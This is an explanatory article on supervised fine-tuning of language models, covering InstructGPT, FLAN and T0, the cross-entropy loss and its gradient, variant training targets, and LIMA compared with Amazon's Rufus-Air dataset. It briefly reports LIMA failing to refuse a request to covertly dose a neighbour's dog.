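# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on example answers, and its limits

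## What is supervised fine-tuning, and where does it come in building an assistant?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text from an enormous corpus and train it further on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response worth imitating. The aim is a model that responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. Many researchers call this stage instruction tuning. It is part of post-training, which is all the training that shapes a model's behaviour after the first long run on general text. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a chapter overview for a handbook on the subject, describes SFT as the standard first step of post-training.

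### Tokens and the base model

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most tokens in English are whole words, but other languages are split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. In their running example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

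The probabilities come from pretraining. A language model is a neural network whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the network predicts each token of a huge body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. To predict that much text well, a network has to pick up a good deal of knowledge, since the token after "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic and the one after "*A Room of One's Own* was written by" depends on literary history. Researchers call the result a base model. It can predict and generate text, but nobody has yet trained it to act as an assistant.

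An answer is only one plausible continuation of a question. Suppose someone gives a base model this line:

> How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?

A question about cleaning a shirt is followed by an answer on some web pages, but on others it is part of a list of questions at the top of a help page, followed by "How do I get coffee out of a wool jumper? Can I bleach coloured fabrics?" A base model that produces those two questions has made no mistake in predicting text, but it hasn't helped the person who asked.

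Something close to this happened with GPT-3, the OpenAI base model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out to improve in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Given an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more instructions to write stories. (The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the problem but didn't pick among the outputs.) OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traces such failures partly to the training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

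Users of base models learned to work around this by writing the opening of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. In one of the sample GPT-3 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues list, a second grader has asked what a passage means, the passage follows, and the prompt ends with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:", so the natural continuation is a good summary. Putting "A:" after a question works the same way.

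Some base models answer questions even when the prompt contains nothing but the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several open base models this way, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and both it and the Llama models did better when the question was placed in a suitable template. Part of the variation presumably comes from differences in pretraining data. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) points out that many web pages consist only of trivia questions and their answers. A model trained on enough of these pages has in effect already practised answering.

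### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model should imitate. For the wine stain, the prompt might be the question above, and the response might be advice from somebody who knows about laundry to blot the stain, rinse it from the back with cold water, then wash the shirt with detergent. SFT trains the base model to raise the probability of the responses in a set of demonstrations. The model still predicts one token after another, as in pretraining, but developers usually train it only on the response tokens, with the prompt as context.

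SFT therefore uses nearly the same procedure as pretraining, but on different text. In a set of demonstrations, every prompt is followed by an attempt to do what it asked. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that the training is called "supervised" because each instruction comes with a response that somebody has supplied as the right one, whereas in ordinary web text the only target is the next word. The hope is that the model will also learn to follow kinds of instructions that were not in the set.

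### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues made the InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in three steps, which later work used as a starting point. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers. Then they trained a second model to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Finally, they used the second model's scores to train the fine-tuned model further.

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. They had passed a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they noticed sensitive content and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors wrote some of the prompts, and the rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's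 website.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent in by customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts because people seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so OpenAI had few to collect until it had a model that could handle them. The roughly 13,000 prompts were also less varied than their number suggests. Many of the contractors' prompts consisted of an instruction with a few worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from one instruction by swapping the examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers'.

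In the next step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-generated answers to the same prompt, most of them from SFT models. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with a label for which is better. The better response is usually called "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so 33,000 prompts gave several hundred thousand pairs. Ranking answers is also easier for contractors than writing demonstrations because, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, a person can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to produce it.

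A reward model is trained on these pairs to take a prompt and a response and output a single number, the score, which a training program can use. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs, which had 6 billion weights, to give the chosen response in each pair a higher score than the rejected one. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would prefer the first response, so equal scores mean a probability of 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read, though it is an imperfect substitute for a human reader. When the researchers held back some contractors' judgements and trained reward models on the rest, the models picked the response those contractors preferred in 69.6% of cases. This is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

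The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes its own responses, without being given a target answer, and the training program updates it according to their scores. For InstructGPT, the program drew a customer's prompt, the model wrote a response, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then changed the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The program also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model's probabilities strayed from those of the SFT model, because without a constraint like this a model can drift toward strange text that the reward model overrates. When the scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, as they did here, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

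The SFT model was used at every stage of this procedure. It generated most of the answers that the contractors ranked, and the researchers built the reward model from its network. RL also started from the SFT model, and the penalty measured how far the model had drifted from it during training. Fine-tuning the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, sustained for a day), compared with 60 for the RL version and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Turning the text predictor into a rudimentary assistant therefore took a little over a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it, though these figures don't include the contractors' labor.

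### Where the method came from

InstructGPT combined two separate lines of research, the older of which did not use demonstrations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, by RL on a reward model. Labellers saw four continuations of a text and chose the best. 5,000 such choices were enough to make the model continue passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For these style tasks, the researchers had first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, which adapted it to fiction but gave it no examples of the target style.

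Ziegler and colleagues also had the model summarise news articles and posts from the forum Reddit, with 60,000 labels for each. They trained one model with RL straight after pretraining, and gave another SFT on human-written summaries before RL. Labellers preferred the summaries from the model without SFT, by 80% to 20% on the Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on the news. This is weak evidence against demonstrations, because the model without SFT mostly copied. In its Reddit summaries, 71% of the sentences came whole from the post, and in its news summaries, 98% came whole from the article. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers suspected that labellers in a hurry were using copying as a quick check of accuracy. The same labellers preferred this model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, which suggests that their preferences were a poor measure of summary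 quality.

SFT in its present form and the term "instruction tuning" come from the other line of research. By 2021 researchers had built hundreds of datasets for testing programs on particular language tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging whether a film review is favourable. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each that put the task into words. A French sentence paired with its English translation, for example, became a request to translate and a reply. They fine-tuned a base model of 137 billion weights on these examples and called it FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters of similar tasks, left one cluster out of training, and tested the model on that cluster. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets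 when neither model had any worked examples in its prompt.

In one side experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions. It did much worse on unseen tasks, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. In another, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that already had the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph. This fits the description of the base model above, because instruction tuning helps mainly when the natural continuation of a request is not the response the user wants.

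Sanh and colleagues ran a similar experiment a month later with a different type of network. They put out an open call for prompts, and 36 contributors at 24 institutions wrote them in deliberately varied styles. The resulting model, T0, was about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3 but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task T0 had never trained on. The two studies had different results for small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion weights and fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity, yet T0 had only 11 billion and improved a great deal. The studies differed in network type, prompt variety and other ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

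The FLAN and T0 collections lacked requests from people who wanted something done. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the staples of academic datasets, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on roughly a million FLAN examples and another on as many from T0, then compared both with a model they had trained on their own 13,000 demonstrations. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model's output to the demonstration-trained model's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. The comparison favoured the demonstration-trained model, because some of its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts and the judges came from the same team of contractors that wrote the demonstrations. Even so, it most likely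 did better because its training examples were more like what users wanted.

A model trained on thousands of demonstrations like the one about the shirt can evidently learn to answer a question instead of adding more questions. It is less clear whether it can also learn facts or skills that pretraining didn't supply. The shirt demonstration also contains one good answer and no bad ones, so it doesn't show that hot water, which can set the stain, is a worse suggestion than another method that would work as well as the one given. A preference pair can include that information, and Jurafsky and Martin single out information about "what not to say" as what preference data adds.

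## What does one step of training on a demonstration do to the model?

The wine-stain demonstration consists of two texts, a question and an answer, but a language model reads a single sequence of tokens. Before training, a program joins the two texts with a chat template, a fixed format that marks who wrote each message. Manning describes a template derived from OpenAI's ChatML format. Each message begins with a special token and the name of a role, and ends with another special token. The role is "system" for background instructions from the developer, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model. The model receives an opening token, "user", the question about the shirt, a closing token, an opening token, "assistant", the advice to blot and rinse, and a closing token.

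When someone later asks the trained model a question, the chat software formats it the same way and ends the prompt right after the word "assistant", so the most likely continuation is an answer. During training the model also learns to end an answer with the closing token, and the software stops generating when that token appears. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training program, warns that with some Qwen base models the user has to specify this token by hand, or the responses won't end properly.

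Formatting mistakes can be hard to notice. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that SmolLM3, the company's model of 3 billion weights, ignored any instruction to play a character such as a pirate. A bug had replaced the system message in every training example with a default one. Some demonstrations therefore showed an assistant talking like a vampire when nothing in the prompt had asked for it, and the model tended to switch character in the middle of a conversation. The benchmark scores had looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them. Hugging Face's team found the problem by chatting with the model.

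### The mask and the loss

To train on the response tokens alone, the program attaches a mask to the sequence, with a 1 for each of the assistant's tokens and a 0 for the others, and multiplies each token's loss by its mask value. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the loss in this form. Each position in the sequence predicts the next token, so the program also has to shift the mask by one place, as NVIDIA explains in *Stage 1*, a guide to its SFT pipeline. The masked tokens stay in the input as context.

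Masking can remove a large part of the data from the loss. A team at Amazon fine-tuned an open base model with 106 billion weights on 9 million examples, which contained 44.5 billion tokens (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026). Of those tokens, 60.8% counted toward the loss. Masking excluded the rest, which were system messages, user messages and the output of tools such as search engines.

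The model now assigns probabilities to the next token at every position, based on the demonstrated text up to that point, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can process every position at once, whereas generation goes one token at a time. However, the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (No Starch Press, 2026) points out.

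The loss for the demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Researchers call it the cross-entropy loss. The logarithms are natural ones, so a demonstrated token with a probability of 0.20 adds 1.61 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which means that the total is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole response.

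Training programs usually report the average loss per token, which can be converted back into a probability. In the Amazon run, the loss fell from 0.84 to 0.42 by the end of the first pass through the data, so the typical probability of a demonstrated token (the geometric mean) rose from about 0.43 to about 0.66.

### The gradient

To lower the loss, the program needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in the model's output. The network's last layer gives every token $k$ in the vocabulary a score $z_k$, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

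$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the demonstrated token, the loss at its position is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum, which is $p_k$ again. The first term contributes −1 for the demonstrated token and nothing for any other. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k - 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

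Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the demonstrated token goes up and every other token goes down.

Suppose the model has got as far as "rinse it from the back with" and considers only three continuations possible. The demonstration has "cold", to which the model gives a probability of 0.20. It gives 0.50 to "cool" and 0.30 to "hot". A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits:

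| Next token | Probability before | Gradient on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" (demonstrated) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.46 |
| "cool" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| "hot" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Raising the logit of "cold" by 0.80 multiplies 0.20 by $e^{0.80}$, giving about 0.45. The other two fall to about 0.30 and 0.22 in the same way. Dividing all three by their sum, 0.97, gives the last column.

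Cool water would have worked about as well as cold for the shirt, but hot water would not. Yet the step pushes "cool" down more than "hot", because the gradient depends only on the model's probabilities and which token was demonstrated. Each alternative is pushed down in proportion to the probability the model gave it, regardless of its quality, which is why SFT has trouble ruling out unacceptable answers.

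The update is also larger when the model gave the demonstrated token a lower probability. At a probability of 0.99 the token's gradient is −0.01, and at 0.01 it is −0.99. Most of the change therefore comes from improbable tokens. These may be what the demonstration is meant to teach, but they may also be typing errors or one writer's odd habits. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) warns that the large updates from improbable tokens can disrupt the model.

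A real training step changes the weights, and the logits change as a result. The program works backwards through the network to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. It combines these gradients across all the response tokens in a batch of demonstrations, and an optimiser turns them into updates. The usual choice, AdamW, takes smaller steps for weights that have had larger gradients in the past. It also shrinks the weights slightly toward zero. With the step sizes developers use, one update normally moves the probabilities much less than in the example.

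The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step on the shirt demonstration also changes its predictions for a prompt about a carpet, or about something unrelated. Without this effect, SFT could not teach a model anything about prompts outside the training set. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how training on one example influences the predictions for others.

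### What the loss would produce with unlimited data

Suppose a very large number of people answer the question about the shirt, and at the same point in the sentence, 60% write "cold", 30% write "cool" and 10% write "hot". The average gradient for each token is the model's probability minus the share of people who wrote it. With the probabilities in the table, that is −0.40 for "cold" and 0.20 for each of the others. Training moves the model's probabilities toward 60%, 30% and 10%, where the average gradient is zero.

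The same holds for whole responses. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a demonstrator gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Since $-\log p = -\log q + \log (q/p)$, averaging over the demonstrators' responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

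The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the demonstrators' responses, which measures how much they vary. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's, which measures how far apart the two are and is zero only when they are identical. In the example, the entropy is 0.90 and the divergence is 0.40, for an average loss of about 1.29. Training can't change the entropy, because it doesn't depend on the weights, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the divergence. Fan (2026) sets out this equivalence in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

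With unlimited data and a network that could represent any distribution, the best possible model would give each answer as often as the demonstrators do, so it would recommend hot water 10% of the time. A real network can at best reach the closest distribution its design allows.

"Closest" depends on the order in which KL divergence compares the two distributions. The order used here heavily penalises a model that leaves out something the demonstrators do, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves. Suppose 10% of demonstrators give a certain answer and the model gives it only one time in a million, but otherwise matches them. The divergence is then about 1.06. If the model instead covers all their answers in the right proportions but puts 10% of its probability on an answer that no demonstrator would give, the divergence is only about 0.11.

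Real datasets are limited. Most prompts have a single response, and a few words into a response, other demonstrations rarely have exactly the same text up to that point. A network with enough capacity could minimise the loss on such data by memorising it, giving each demonstrated response a probability close to 1. How close it gets depends a good deal on how large the updates are and how long training continues.

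### Practical choices

The **learning rate** scales every update, and in SFT it is typically 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, according to Manning. If the rate is too high, the model loses general abilities it acquired in pretraining, and if it is too low, the demonstrations hardly change the model. A larger batch can support a higher rate, because averaging the gradient over more text makes it less noisy. Olmo 3's rate was 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵, partly because each of its batches contained more useful tokens. Chang and colleagues settled on a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 4,096 sequences, after trial runs at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and above were unstable. Their rate rose to its peak over the first 100 steps and then fell toward a tenth of it, a common kind of schedule.

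An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The Amazon team trained for three epochs. The training loss dropped at the start of each repeat pass, when the model was trained on the same examples again, and ended at 0.34. Scores on separate tests of mathematics, science and instruction-following levelled off during the first epoch and then varied only within the noise. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is still improving. The team used a version from partway through the second epoch for the next stage of training.

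Repetition seems to help more when the alternative is a single pass over a larger dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on demonstrations containing long step-by-step reasoning and found that, for the same number of updates, several epochs on a small dataset gave substantially better results than fewer passes over a large one. This need not conflict with the Amazon result, because that team was adding updates after a full pass over 9 million examples. Nobody has a good explanation for why memorising a small set of reasoning examples should help with new problems.

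Packing puts several demonstrations end to end in one sequence. Demonstrations vary greatly in length, and without packing, the program pads the short ones with empty tokens to match the longest in the batch, so the hardware spends time processing padding. A program that packs should keep the model from using one demonstration as context for another, or the model might learn connections between examples that just happened to share a sequence.

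Longer demonstrations influence the total loss more because they have more tokens, with or without packing. In the Amazon data, mathematics and agentic coding made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens counted in the loss. Some programs give each example equal weight instead, but No Starch Press recommends weighting by token for most purposes.

**Training on the prompt.** Leaving the prompt out of the loss is standard, but opinions differ on how much it matters. *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a post for alignment researchers, calls training on the whole transcript by far the most common mistake its author sees in their experiments. A model trained this way practises writing users' questions, which is rarely the goal. The Hugging Face team found that, on SmolLM3, masking the user's messages usually raised scores by only a few points. The gain was largest on IFEval,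 which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints. The team suspected that the model trained with masking was less likely to restate the prompt.

Other researchers propose including prompt tokens in the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) applies the loss to both the instruction and the response, excluding only the template tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for prompt and response tokens. The usual mask is then the special case where prompt tokens have weight 0 and response tokens have weight 1. The paper argues that a model with no training signal from prompts may handle unfamiliar ones badly, and that full weight on the responses may make it overfit to their stock phrases.

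### SFT as a choice of target

Some researchers have changed the loss itself. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a way to compare these variants that starts from the gradient above. The 1 and the 0s subtracted from the model's probabilities are themselves a probability distribution, with all its weight on the demonstrated token. Xie and colleagues call this the target. Their general form for it is

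$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde{\pi}$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the demonstrated token $y$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of trust in that token. The remaining weight goes to $\tilde{\pi}$, some distribution over plausible next tokens. Training toward $Q$ gives each logit a gradient of $p_k - Q_k$. Conversely, any loss with gradient $g_k$ on the logits implies the target $Q_k = p_k - g_k$.

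Ordinary SFT puts the whole target on the demonstrated token ($\gamma = 1$). Label smoothing, an old technique for reducing overconfidence, spreads a fixed share of the target evenly over the vocabulary. Probability-weighted SFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to that probability and giving the rest of the target to the model's current distribution. Distillation replaces the demonstrated token with the probabilities of a second model, the teacher.

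The table applies each of these to the shirt example, with 10% smoothing and an imaginary teacher that gives "cold" and "cool" 0.45 each and "hot" 0.10. The last row is Target-SFT, the loss that Xie and colleagues propose. It also sets $\gamma$ to the model's probability for the demonstrated token, but fills the rest of the target with a blend of the model's and teacher's probabilities. In the table, this blend uses only the teacher's probabilities.

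| Loss | Trust in "cold" | Target for "cold", "cool", "hot" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.80, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Label smoothing | 0.90 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | −0.73, 0.47, 0.27 |
| Probability-weighted SFT | 0.20 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.24 | −0.16, 0.10, 0.06 |
| Distillation | 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | −0.25, 0.05, 0.20 |
| Target-SFT | 0.20 | 0.56, 0.36, 0.08 | −0.36, 0.14, 0.22 |

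Label smoothing and probability weighting weaken the push, but "cool" is still pushed harder than "hot". The order reverses only in the last two rows, because the teacher adds information that wasn't in the demonstration, namely that cool water is a good answer and hot water is a poor one. A teacher that rated hot water highly would have pushed the model the other way.

Another weakness of probability weighting is that the update approaches zero as the model's probability for the demonstrated token does. This helps if the token is a mistake, but a low probability can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge the demonstration was supposed to supply. Xie and colleagues therefore added the teacher, which still gives the model some correction in such cases. Target-SFT had the best average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset that they tested.

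The framework describes the direction of an update better than its size. Doubling the ordinary SFT loss has the same effect on a plain gradient step as doubling the learning rate, but the formula $Q_k = p_k - g_k$ then gives "cool" a target of −0.50, which is not a valid probability. Xie and colleagues deal with this by restricting the loss weights to between 0 and 1 and treating any overall factor as part of the learning rate.

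They also object that ordinary SFT treats every demonstrated token as the only right one. This is true of a single update, but over many demonstrations of the same prompt, the one-sided targets average out to the demonstrators' real distribution, with "cool" at its 30%. The objection still matters because a dataset seldom contains many answers to the same prompt. With one answer per prompt, any information about the alternatives has to come from elsewhere, and these methods get it from the model's own earlier training or from a teacher.

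## How many demonstrations are needed, and do they teach anything new?

Developers have built assistants from very different numbers of demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples with about 685,000 response tokens. In September 2026, Chang and colleagues described training Amazon's Rufus-Air on 9.01 million examples with 27.0 billion response tokens, which is about 9,000 times as many examples and 40,000 times as many response tokens. It isn't obvious what the additional examples contribute if 1,000 are enough.

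### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, with responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took most of the examples from websites and wrote 200 themselves.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
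| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an academic collection | 50 | 92 |

The researchers took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A program then discarded answers that were very short or long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they used each article's title as the prompt and its text as the response. They chose the Reddit stories by hand, because jokes there often get more votes than useful replies. When they wrote answers themselves, they usually acknowledged the question first.

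The LIMA researchers trained their model for 15 epochs, then picked a version from between the fifth and tenth by reading responses to 50 held-out prompts. They couldn't rely on the loss to choose, because the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training, normally a sign of overfitting, while the quality of the model's responses improved.

The researchers evaluated the model, also called LIMA, by showing crowd workers its response to each of 300 new prompts beside another system's response. The workers rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The comparisons used the versions available in April 2023. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI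 model. The 43% is impressive for so little data, but the workers still preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures.

They used a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, to study which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity.** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers admit.
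- **Quality.** The filtered Stack Exchange examples beat an unfiltered sample of the same size by half a point.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference.

All the extra examples in the last result came from the same site, so it shows only that adding more examples of the same kind does little to raise a helpfulness grade. Adding a new kind of example had a large effect. None of the original 1,000 examples contained a conversation of several turns, and in ten test conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

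LIMA was less successful at refusals. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote responses that declined all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. The 13 examples were apparently enough to teach the model how to refuse, but not enough to teach it which requests to refuse. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what would "look natural", it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

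### Amazon's nine million

Chang and colleagues sorted their data into six categories. In "agent" examples, the model works through a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The last column of the table shows the average number of response tokens per example.

| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Response tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
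| General agent | 3.57 million | 39.6% | 3.84 billion | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 1.60 million | 17.7% | 3.30 billion | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and engineering | 1.36 million | 15.1% | 2.37 billion | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Mathematics | 1.15 million | 12.7% | 7.96 billion | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 0.79 million | 8.8% | 4.25 billion | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 0.55 million | 6.1% | 5.32 billion | 19.7% | 9,700 |

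More than half of the examples in Amazon's data are general tool use and chat, while nearly two thirds of the tokens are mathematics and programming. LIMA's data included some programming questions from Stack Exchange but no long chains of reasoning and no tool use, and its evaluation hardly covered either. So most of Amazon's data is for abilities that LIMA's developers did not train and hardly tested.

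The Amazon team took these demonstrations from 17 public datasets, converted them to one format, and removed 4,187 examples that overlapped or nearly overlapped with its benchmarks. Other language models had generated many of the responses. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B supplied much of the mathematical reasoning, and models including Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS supplied examples of tool use. Most of the human-written text is in the prompts, which include olympiad problems, GitHub bug reports and real users' messages to chatbots.

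It is hard to tell how much of this data the model needed. Since its test scores levelled off within the first epoch, a smaller dataset might have done as well on those tests. Chang and colleagues regard a large and varied SFT stage as the foundation for the RL that follows, but they acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than controlled comparisons.

### Where demonstrations come from

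Demonstrations originally came from human writers, as in InstructGPT and LIMA. These writers can supply knowledge and judgement that no existing model has, but they are slow. LIMA names the mental effort of writing good examples as the main limitation of its approach.

A stronger model can produce far more text than people can, at much lower cost, including reasoning thousands of tokens long that few people would have the patience to write. A model trained on this text imitates the stronger model's mistakes and mannerisms along with its skill.

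Developers can also train a model on its own answers. They have it attempt each problem many times and keep the attempts that pass some check, which amounts to a simple form of RL. This works well for a mathematics problem with a known solution. It is harder for the wine stain, because no program can look up whether a piece of laundry advice is right. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, and a problem the model never solves yields no demonstrations.

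Because the loss is the same in all of these cases, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that it makes little sense to ask what SFT can teach without asking who or what produced the demonstrations.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should suffice. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a dominant view of what SFT does.

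The most direct evidence for it comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The differences were concentrated near the beginning of answers, and many were words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or that belong to refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts. Llama 2's chat version had been through RLHF as well as SFT, but Lin and colleagues found much the same pattern in two models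 that had been through SFT alone.

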